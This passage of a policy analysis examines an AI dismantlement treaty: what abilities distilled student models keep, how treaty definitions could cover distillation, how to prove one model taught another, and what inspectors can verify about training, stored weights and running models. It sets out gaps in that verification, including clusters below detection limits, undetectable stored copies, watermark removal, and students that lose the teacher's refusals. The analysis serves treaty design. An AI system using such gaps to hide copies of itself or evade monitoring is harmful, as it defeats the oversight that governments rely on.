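A small network can store fewer facts than a large one. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies in 2024 and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Morris and colleagues used random strings in 2025 and put the limit at about 3.6 bits. By the lower estimate, a student with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, while a teacher with a trillion parameters can hold 2 trillion. The student can therefore store at most 0.7 percent of what the teacher could.

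This limits the student's breadth much more than its depth in one field. English text contains roughly one bit of information per character, so a student with a capacity of 14 billion bits could hold about 14,000 books of a million characters each. A specialist library of 1,000 such books would take up about 7 percent of that capacity, and an owner who needs only one dangerous skill can leave out unrelated knowledge.

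Learning the library takes more compute than the example above, because the models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments stored 2 bits per parameter only after seeing each fact about 1,000 times. The 1,000 books contain around 250 million tokens, so 1,000 repetitions would take about 10²² FLOP, which is MIRI's monitoring threshold. With 100 repetitions, the models stored about half as much per parameter. That would still be more than enough capacity for the library, and the run would take a tenth of the compute.

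In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, that showed similar skill at contest math but differed in factual knowledge. With tools, both scored about 98 percent on the 2025 AIME, a math contest. On SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, the larger model scored 17 percent and the smaller 7 percent without web access. OpenAI said only that techniques from its most advanced internal models had informed their training, so it is unclear how much distillation contributed to this pattern.

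Long tasks are another weakness, because small errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in only 37 percent of attempts, while one that is right 99.9 percent of the time succeeds in 90 percent. Sinha and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving models the plan and the facts they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Larger models correctly completed many more steps, even when the small ones were almost perfect on a single step. A short test can therefore hide much of the gap between a student and its teacher.

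Researchers disagree about how well a student performs outside the subjects its teacher's answers covered. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style and closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks the answers barely covered. They improved much more when the training answers resembled the test.

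Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports the opposite for newer models. In the company's own research, a student distilled from a leading model could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the training exchanges contained little about either. Anthropic gave no figures, and it has a commercial interest in stopping others from distilling its models. But the two findings could both be right, because the 2023 students copied mostly short chat answers, while recent students copy long passages of reasoning, and learning to reason better helps in many subjects. A treaty shouldn't assume that a student must be trained on dangerous material to become dangerous.

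### Which dangerous abilities survive

Whether these losses matter depends on what the owner wants the student to do and how much tools can make up for them. Gaps in factual knowledge are the easiest to close, because the student can look facts up. In 2022 Izacard and colleagues built Atlas, an 11-billion-parameter model that searches a collection of documents before it answers. It beat a 540-billion-parameter model by about 3 points on a test of factual questions. A thousand books stored as plain text take up about a gigabyte, so the owner can keep them on the same drive as the student.

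Tools also help with long tasks if a program can tell whether each step has worked. If a student model succeeds on each step 99 percent of the time and gets one more independent try after each failure, it fails on only one step in 10,000 and completes 100 steps in 99 percent of attempts. Small models take little compute to run, so many retries are practical. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of compute to run a model can usually replace about 99 percent of its training compute.

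**Persuasion and fraud** depend little on the capabilities a student model loses. Puri cites a 2025 study in which models with 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. Puri also estimated that ten V100s, chips from 2017, could run all the disinformation, phishing and voice-cloning campaigns in the analysis. Ordinary jobs such as transcribing calls or predicting protein shapes needed more computing than these campaigns. Any compute threshold low enough to cover the campaigns would also cover much of the economy, so a dismantlement agreement should probably leave them to the police.

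Distilled models also retain much of the large model's performance on narrow military and surveillance tasks. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a Chinese military unit that distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into small models for summarising computer code. The unit's researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between the small models' summaries and GPT-3.5's. Engineers at a state-owned company distilled security models to fit the processors inside street cameras.

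Breaking into networks is a harder case, and probably the most important one for the agreement. It takes broad knowledge of software and a long sequence of steps, which both favour the teacher, though the student can look up documentation and usually gets immediate feedback on whether a step worked. Anthropic reports that Z.ai, also called Zhipu, had a leading American model solve hacking exercises before releasing GLM-5.3, the model that could turn published security fixes into working attacks. But GLM-5.3 is a large model, and nobody has shown how much of its skill came from that teacher.

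Distillation probably weakens a model's ability to help with biological weapons more than its ability to hack. Retrieval can supply published facts, but a small model may fail to identify which of them matter, and some practical knowledge has never been written down. It can also take days to discover that a laboratory step has failed, so repeated attempts help much less than they do in hacking. Advanced AI research is similar, since it involves long projects whose results are slow and expensive to check. A distilled model could still be useful in either field as part of a larger system.

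These judgements are about a student of around 7 billion parameters. A 200-billion-parameter student would also fit under MIRI's monitoring threshold, and it would lose far less of the teacher's ability. Rivals also can't count on the student to inherit the teacher's refusals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* warns that students can copy a model's abilities without its safety measures.

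### Adding the teacher's compute

A treaty could close the gap by counting the compute used to train the teacher as well as the student. This is the most far-reaching form of the upstream counting described earlier. Suppose the distilled sibling of Kestrel, the invented flagship, has 7 billion parameters and was first trained on 18 trillion tokens. The compute attributed to it would depend almost entirely on the counting rule.

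| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10²⁴? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distillation run | 3 × 10²⁰ | No | No |
| All of the student's training | 7.6 × 10²³ | No | No |
| All of the student's training, multiplied by ten | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| All of the student's and Kestrel's training | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The multiplier comes from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, which found that American and EU rules left it unclear whether a teacher's compute counts when the teacher is below the threshold. It recommends that regulators allow for distillation cutting the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. The table applies the full reduction. Alibaba's comparison gives the figure some support, since learning from the teacher's grading took a tenth as long as reinforcement learning. But the reduction may be much larger for a single skill, and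 Kestrel's student is still below a threshold of 10²⁵ after the multiplier is applied.

Adding all of Kestrel's compute to the student's covers the student under any plausible threshold, but it would also cover a spam filter trained on a few thousand of Kestrel's answers. Interconnects calls training on model-written data arguably the most useful everyday method in AI research, and both American academics and large companies use it. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI, so a developer may train on Kestrel's answers without knowing it.

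Drafters would do better to exempt students based on their ability than on how little they learned from the teacher. "A little" is hard to define when 1,000 answers nearly doubled a model's score in mathematics. The agreement could cover a model if a covered system helped to train it and it reaches a set level on a test of dangerous skills, lower than the level for other models. This rule would exempt a spam filter but might cover Kestrel's student.

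### Laws that mention distillation

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to "covered model derivatives" of large models, including unmodified copies, fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. A distilled model is none of these, because its weights are not taken from the large model.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before the governor negotiated changes, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made from one of those by "knowledge distillation", if the distilled model's computing cost more than $5 million. The bill defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

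Each part of that definition would leave a gap in a treaty. The $5 million minimum spares start-ups, but it would also exempt Kestrel's student, which would cost a few hundred dollars to distil and whose first training would cost only about $500,000 at Heim and Koessler's price. "Supervised learning" might exclude a student that learns from its own attempts while the teacher grades them. An owner could also avoid the definition by making the student slightly larger than the teacher, or by claiming that its abilities are not "similar" because it can only break into networks. A treaty should instead refer to any use of a covered system's outputs, probabilities or grades in training another model, whatever the size or cost.

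### A ban before the agreement takes effect

Negotiators could also forbid distillation from covered systems that have not yet been destroyed. Without such a ban, owners would have a strong incentive to distil as much as possible between signing and destruction. Like the cut-off for legacy models, the ban's starting date should fall before the talks become public.

The ban would also have to cover stored answers. The 8 billion tokens in the example take up about 32 gigabytes as plain text, which fits on a memory stick, and an owner could train a student on them years after erasing the teacher. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents published by AsiaOne, shows how this practice already works. A former Alibaba engineer said the attraction was that a team can keep the answer to an expensive query and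 use it again.

Other people hold such answers too. Anthropic found that some resellers of access to Claude had saved their customers' conversations and sold them to AI companies. A ban that applied only to the teacher model's owner wouldn't cover those collections. The agreement also has to cover models distilled from distilled models because, as CNAS points out, once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can distil from that developer's model.

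Distilled models that already exist are the hardest case. A ban reaching back to 2024 would cover many of the small models that companies sell today. If existing models were exempt, each side would keep whatever it had distilled before the cutoff date, which would currently favour the United States because the side with the better flagship usually has the better distilled models. The American and Chinese governments also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. AsiaOne reports that at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned that some of it might be theft, while Chinese officials called it a standard technique and made no firm commitments.

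### Proving which model taught which

All these rules require someone to prove that a particular teacher model was used to train a particular student model. The 2026 dispute over unauthorised distillation of American models tested how well this can be proved with help from intelligence agencies and some of the world's best-equipped companies.

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It linked one campaign to its alleged source by matching request metadata with the public profiles of senior staff, according to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*. In another campaign, the traffic matched the accused company's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half the requests moved to it within a day. By September, Anthropic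 had named more companies and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

This is good evidence that answers were taken from the teacher model. It is harder to show that a student model was trained on them, but this was easier for Anthropic because several companies also used Claude to build their training systems. For example, Anthropic reports that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. A more careful company would have used its own model for that work, and Anthropic would not have seen it.

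The American government went further in July, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology to make Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee replied that Anthropic's Fable 5 had come out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, as Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). The reply is only partly convincing, because two weeks is far too short to train a frontier model from scratch but could be enough to fine-tune a nearly finished one on another model's answers.

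In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) repeated the claim, stating that Moonshot had used significant Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. This fits poorly with Anthropic's report from the same month, which says that only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos class of models and discusses attempts to distill Fable only in its account of Zhipu.

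The agencies' dates are also hard to reconcile. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released the original V3 and R1 in December 2024 and January 2025, and the two American models came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, and they may hold secret evidence. Still, a rival government would use such discrepancies to dispute the claims. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called them "groundless and legally unsound".

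A model's answers about its own identity are not reliable evidence that it was distilled from another model. Cheung describes a study in which researchers got past Chinese models' usual descriptions of themselves. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. Distillation could explain these answers, but so could ordinary training on web pages containing chatbot conversations. Questioning a model through a commercial service is even less reliable, because Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude. The answers testers got from those services could therefore have come from Claude, the supposed teacher.

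Watermarks are more promising. A developer can slightly bias a model's word choices in a pattern that readers don't notice, and traces can survive in a student. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could detect these traces with high confidence even when only 5 percent of the training text carried the watermark. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the government found American watermarks in many Chinese models. But Cheung also found a paper by researchers linked to the Chinese military on removing watermarks while keeping the abilities learned from the teacher.

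Proving that one model was distilled from another also doesn't show how much the student gained. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main one. According to CNAS, measuring the gain directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the teacher's answers, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model. A treaty should therefore avoid any rule that depends on how much the teacher contributed.

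Under a dismantlement agreement, an accuser would be in a much weaker position than in 2026, when an American company ran the teacher model, saw the traffic and could have watermarked the answers. When a state distils its own flagship model, no outsider sees the traffic, and the state has no reason to add a watermark.

Destroying the large model would also destroy the best remaining evidence of whether a small model was distilled from it, since nobody could compare the two. Before the owner erases the large model, inspectors could ask it a few thousand secret questions and record the probabilities behind its answers. A small model trained to match the large model's probabilities would probably resemble this record more closely than an unrelated model would, although a model that was only trained on the same data might resemble it too. The two governments would have to keep the record under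 joint seal, because a few thousand answers from a large model are enough to start training another small one.

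## What a rival can check

A definition is useful to a government only if the government can check whether its rival has complied. Inspectors must therefore be able to detect systems smaller than the smallest dangerous one, wherever the line is drawn between what to dismantle and what to keep. Otherwise a government could keep a dangerous system that its rival could not find.

Whether a model counts as large depends on what its owner is doing with it. Training takes compute, storage takes disk space, and running the model takes chips with enough memory. A model can be large by one of these measures and small by the others.

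### Detecting training

Barnett's condition for training is that advanced models need clusters large enough for inspectors to monitor, and that any model someone could train below the threshold is harmless.

Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. An H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so the biggest sites need large power lines and give off heat that satellites can detect. Under their timetable, inspectors would monitor every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. The timetable allows two years to find the rest, down to the limit of 16, but the draft treaty gives governments only 120 days to locate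 them all.

Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident, finding that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts. In one small test they cite, a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every site below. They don't think a rival can fully rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state is trying to hide it. Sales records also leave a gap. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would still leave about a million unexplained. But their 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

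The number of chips in a cluster limits how large a training run it can finish in a reasonable time. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, 100 H100s perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. Inspectors who could find every cluster of that size would therefore detect four-month runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. As training methods improve, the compute needed for a dangerous model falls towards that level, and the time until it gets there is:

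Years until the condition fails = log(compute a dangerous model needs now ÷ smallest run inspectors can detect) ÷ log(yearly reduction factor)

Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP now, a hundred times the smallest detectable run. The condition fails after log 100 ÷ log 3, or about 4.2, years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and after about 1.1 years if it falls sixtyfold a year. These rates are the lowest and highest estimates that Barnett cites. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year gives two years. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of detection.

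| Smallest cluster inspectors can find (H100-equivalents) | Largest run it can finish in four months (FLOP) | Years until failure at 3 times a year | At 10 times | At 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10²⁶ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10²⁵ | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 10²⁴ | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 5.9 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

If Koopmanschap and Barten are right about where detection becomes unreliable, the condition is already close to failing in this example. Learning to detect clusters of 100 chips instead of 1,000 would be a great achievement for any intelligence agency, but at the fastest rate it would delay failure by less than seven months.

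Slowing the improvement in training methods would help more. If a ban on research cut the yearly reduction to a factor of 1.5, inspectors who could find clusters of 100 chips would have more than 11 years. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps only hundreds of people are critical to frontier work, so governments could interview many of them and track where they work. Barnett points out that such restrictions would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research. This is a particular problem for dismantlement, because a government that secretly kept a strong model could use it for that research.

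The starting figure of 10²⁶ is also an assumption, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Barnett warns that governments may recognise the danger point only after passing it. If the true figure is 10²⁵, the 4.2 years shrink to 2.1.

### Finding stored copies

Model weights of any size are too easy to store for the condition to be met. Barnett puts the weights of a top open model at a terabyte, which fits easily on an ordinary disk. A student model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits per weight, takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, the size of a film. The top model's file is nearly 300 times larger, but this makes almost no difference to an inspector. Even a model a hundred times larger than the top model would fit on a handful of big disks.

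Inspectors can't use electricity consumption or heat to find a model copy stored on an unplugged disk. Finding a forbidden copy would prove a breach, but searching a thousand buildings without finding one would be only weak evidence that none exists. Records from the training period can't rule out hidden copies either. Barnett thinks a copy could have left the training hardware even if the developer had kept tamper-proof logs throughout, and few existing models are likely to have logs that a rival would trust.

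A definition based on possession covers something no rival can check. But a stored model can't do anything until someone runs it, and running it takes hardware.

### Detecting a running model

For a model to run at a useful speed, its weights should fit in the chips' memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a terabyte of weights needs 13 H100s for memory alone. The MIRI draft lets owners leave clusters of up to 16 undeclared. A cluster of 16 would have 280 gigabytes left for the text the model is working on, and that many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

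Scher and colleagues set this limit mainly to hold back secret training, but it also lets an owner run a flagship model without declaring the chips. They say the limit might have to drop to 8 H100s. That many chips hold only 640 gigabytes, so a terabyte of weights would no longer fit, but a smaller or compressed model would. Scher and colleagues already expect a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce.

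The 3.5-gigabyte student model runs on a single consumer graphics card. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that people can already run small models on a laptop. Covering such models would mean monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

How much this matters depends on what an owner could do with a single copy. Suppose 16 chips running a large model together process 5,000 tokens a second, or about 430 million a day. The UK AI Security Institute allowed models 50 million tokens for each attempt at its hacking tasks, so the owner could make eight or nine attempts of that length a day. A data centre with 100,000 chips could make more than 50,000 at the same rate. The hidden copy couldn't replace a national workforce or run a large research programme,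 but its owner might need only one successful attack on a power company.

### How far verification can go

Barnett concludes that governments should prevent anyone from training catastrophically dangerous models. Once such a model exists, Barnett would at least monitor what its developer runs and watch for copies leaving the site, but accepts that a copy may have left before monitoring began.

This is good advice for future models, but two governments negotiating over dismantlement have already missed the chance to follow it for some existing ones. Barnett's argument implies that they can never have proof that those models are gone. The argument is also a reason to stop new training before negotiating over old models, because every dangerous model trained in the meantime adds another file whose deletion nobody can confirm.

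Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful, partly because they focus on a narrower problem, AI development and deployment that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. For activity on that scale, they think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could reveal a breach if the others failed. They also discuss, more briefly, which layers might work for a frontier model running on a small scale.

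| Layer | What it relies on | Could it reveal small-scale use of a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity | Possibly |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips | Possibly |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use and similar signals | Unlikely, because the use is smaller than the measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches | Unlikely, because few people need to be involved |
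| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information themselves | Unlikely, for the same reason |

Baker and colleagues left small-scale use out of their main analysis. Checking it would intrude on smaller computing centres and even consumer hardware, and they see some benefit in limiting what governments can monitor. But they acknowledge that a frontier model could be dangerous even when run on a small scale. Whether it would be is probably the most important question they leave open for a dismantlement agreement.

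The two layers that might reveal small-scale use both depend on strict control of the weights, for example through encryption that only monitored chips can undo. The developers of today's models didn't control the weights this strictly from the start. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors can monitor everything a model does only if they know about every running copy, which may require keeping the weights in a few secure sites from training onwards. They think security that could withstand the most capable states may take many years to develop. These methods could therefore suit a joint successor, but they come too late for most of the models it would replace.

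Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them.

| Kind of agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources towards a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
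| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Replacing national systems with a joint one would involve several rows of this table. Building the joint system means pooling resources, which states can already verify. Removing the old systems from data centres falls under the second row, and removing them from drones and other weapons falls under the last. If the two governments signed today, each could confirm that the other was contributing to the new system years before it could confirm that the other had stopped using the old ones.

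Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions. For example, they supposed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work. Their conclusion that data centres can be checked depends on installing special monitoring hardware and building a data centre that both sides trust to run checks without revealing secrets. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack again argues that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing what states and companies want to protect. But these tools check computations, so they can't reveal a model stored unused on a disk.

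AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) takes the most optimistic position and dismisses the need for new technology. It proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Auditors would also compare chip makers' sales records with the chips each side declared. The commentary appeared a week after more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development.

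Inspectors with that much access could reliably list a company's models and determine which ones came from which. Without such inspections, a rival can learn this only from the owner's declarations. Inspectors would be less able to show that no systems covered by the agreement existed outside the company. The proposal relies on counting the world's chips with confidence, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unexplained.

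It also plays down the loss of secrecy, arguing that states can already steal AI companies' secrets fairly easily. If so, others may already have copies of the weights, and the original owner's promise to delete its own is worth even less.

### Covering hardware instead of models

Since chips are easier to find than files, the two governments could base their main obligations on chips. Each would declare every cluster above a set size, move it to a monitored site and let the other side count the chips. Inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether one model was derived from another, and owners can't copy chips the way they can copy files.

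Advanced chips also come from very few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could keep tracking new chips even if the treaty's threshold fell a long way. They expect the search for hidden existing chips to fail before the tracking of new ones does.

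Those hidden chips may become less of a problem over time. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips usually stay in use for only a few years, so a secret stock without new supplies would gradually become less useful. A hidden file doesn't wear out, but its owner will always need hardware to run it.

The drawback of a rule about chips is that it affects everyone who uses them. Under the MIRI draft, an owner must switch chips off if inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing. This is the most reliable check available, but it also stops any medical research or banking on the same machines. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would go further. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to respond. They still chose to let monitored chips keep running because they wanted people to keep the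 benefits of existing AI.

Technology that checks chips without switching them off isn't ready. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones most needed to verify a treaty were the least developed. Even a perfect system for large clusters would miss the student model on a consumer graphics card.

### Monitoring what chips run

Inspectors could instead leave the chips on and try to identify the models running on them. Some of the most promising monitoring tools don't help with this. Scher and Thiergart favour slowing the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can still run a text model but the groups can't work together on a large training run. This helps enforce a limit on training, but it deliberately leaves each group able to run models that a dismantlement agreement would forbid.

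Scher and Thiergart also describe a method that could be adapted for dismantlement. Inspectors get temporary access to a data centre's code and confirm that a permitted model is running. They record the chips' power use, memory activity and network traffic, and train a program to recognise that pattern. After the inspectors lose access to the code, the program keeps monitoring the chips and reports any activity that doesn't match the patterns of permitted work. Scher and Thiergart think the method could be ready in under two years. Earlier programs of this kind classified computing work successfully, but researchers hadn't tested them against deliberate deception by a state.

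The readings depend much more on a model's design and size than on the values of its weights. To tell a banned model from a permitted one of the same design, inspectors would need another check, such as rerunning a sample of the declared work and comparing the outputs. They would have to do this on computers that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Monitoring also creates a risk of espionage. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that even a series of narrow reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. A rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. A government that fears this will disclose less, which will make its rival more suspicious and lead it to ask for more access, and the fear of spying will grow. Better monitoring technology could therefore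 make an agreement harder to reach.

Daley's remedy is a monitoring system that reveals only whether a party is complying and lets that party check what the system has collected. Researchers have made progress in small tests, but nobody has shown that such a system would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state. Even if one did, a government could be sure only about the chips it knew of.

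### Declarations, challenge inspections and whistleblowers

For everything else, a government would depend on its rival's declarations and on some chance of exposing a lie. A declaration of every covered system, cluster and derived model proves little at first, but it commits the owner to an account that inspectors can check against sales records, interviews and intelligence for years. If an undeclared cluster is found, inspectors don't have to prove what it was for, because failing to declare it is itself a breach.

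The MIRI draft lets a country request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the executive council calling for one, and meanwhile officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Each country can face up to 20 such inspections a year. These rules suit a building full of chips, which takes a long time to empty, but they are much less suited to finding a disk.

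The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires the executive council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, which is a serious flaw because the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modelled this part of the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote against it within 12 hours. Two countries can't copy that voting rule, but each could allow the other a fixed number of inspections a year and give up the right to refuse them.

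Whistleblowers are especially valuable because they may know about a stored model that no instrument can detect. The draft promises them and their families asylum, forbids retaliation and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from coming forward. Baker and colleagues think such programmes would be fairly simple to set up, but that their success would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were.

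A breach is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. The paper on DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors. A secret training project with that many people would have about an 86 percent chance of exposure within a year. If only five people knew about a stored copy, the chance would be about 5 percent in the first year and 40 percent over ten years. The real chances could be much lower, since a government would choose people it trusted. Still, the risk of exposure builds up over time, and it rises if the government wants to do anything ambitious with the model, because that usually involves more people.

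### The 1963 test ban

Even together, these measures would leave some systems that a rival couldn't detect. Negotiators had a similar problem in the early 1960s, when they tried to ban nuclear tests. Explosions in the air spread radioactive material that other countries could detect, but they couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake with instruments alone. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union saw such visits as an opportunity for spying.

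By early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the Americans were asking for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a scientific calculation. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspections would work. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

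Under the partial ban, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the air, which greatly reduced the fallout that people breathed and ate. But the ban did little to slow the arms race, because both countries kept developing new weapons through underground tests for almost three more decades. States didn't conclude a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has never come into force.

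An AI agreement on the same pattern would cover large training runs and the use of national systems in big data centres, but not stored files or small clusters. Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 treaty as a precedent for matching obligations to what states can verify at each stage. Such an agreement could prevent either country from running millions of copies of a powerful model for its army or its researchers. If the two governments mainly fear that, the agreement would be worth having even though each might keep a few copies.

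However, the comparison with the 1963 test ban is less encouraging if rivals mainly fear a single attack. That treaty left out underground tests, which were the least harmful to people elsewhere because the ground contained most of the radioactive material. The AI systems that a similar treaty left out might be just as dangerous as those it covered. A flagship model in storage is the same model that once filled a data centre, and a smaller model trained on its outputs may keep the one skill that worries a rival most.

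Governments could also ban systems that they can't detect, as they did with biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, still has no standing system of inspection. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Other governments learned much of what they knew about the programme from a Soviet scientist who defected in 1989. The ban gave them grounds to demand that the programme stop, but for years it had restrained only the countries that chose to obey it.

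A similar ban for AI would have some value because it would make keeping a hidden copy illegal, give potential whistleblowers a clear breach to report, and justify penalties if the copy were found. But a government might treat the promise as proof and give up something it would need if the promise were false. For example, it might stop repairing software flaws because the best hacking models had been declared dismantled.

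Daley sees how much doubt to accept as a political decision, though technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers. Opponents of an agreement can always describe another way to cheat and insist on inspections that would rule it out. Daley suggests that the two countries test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden, so that they at least agree on what the instruments can detect. An international group of scientists did similar work on detecting nuclear tests for two decades, and the 1996 treaty used many of the results. AI negotiators would need answers much sooner because the compute needed for a dangerous model may be falling quickly.

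An AI agreement can therefore reasonably forbid more than inspectors can check, provided that neither government's safety depends on the rules they can't check. Before signing, each government should assume that its rival will secretly keep one copy of its best model and a few small models distilled from it, and ask whether the agreement would still leave it better off. If not, more inspections of data centres won't make the agreement worth signing.
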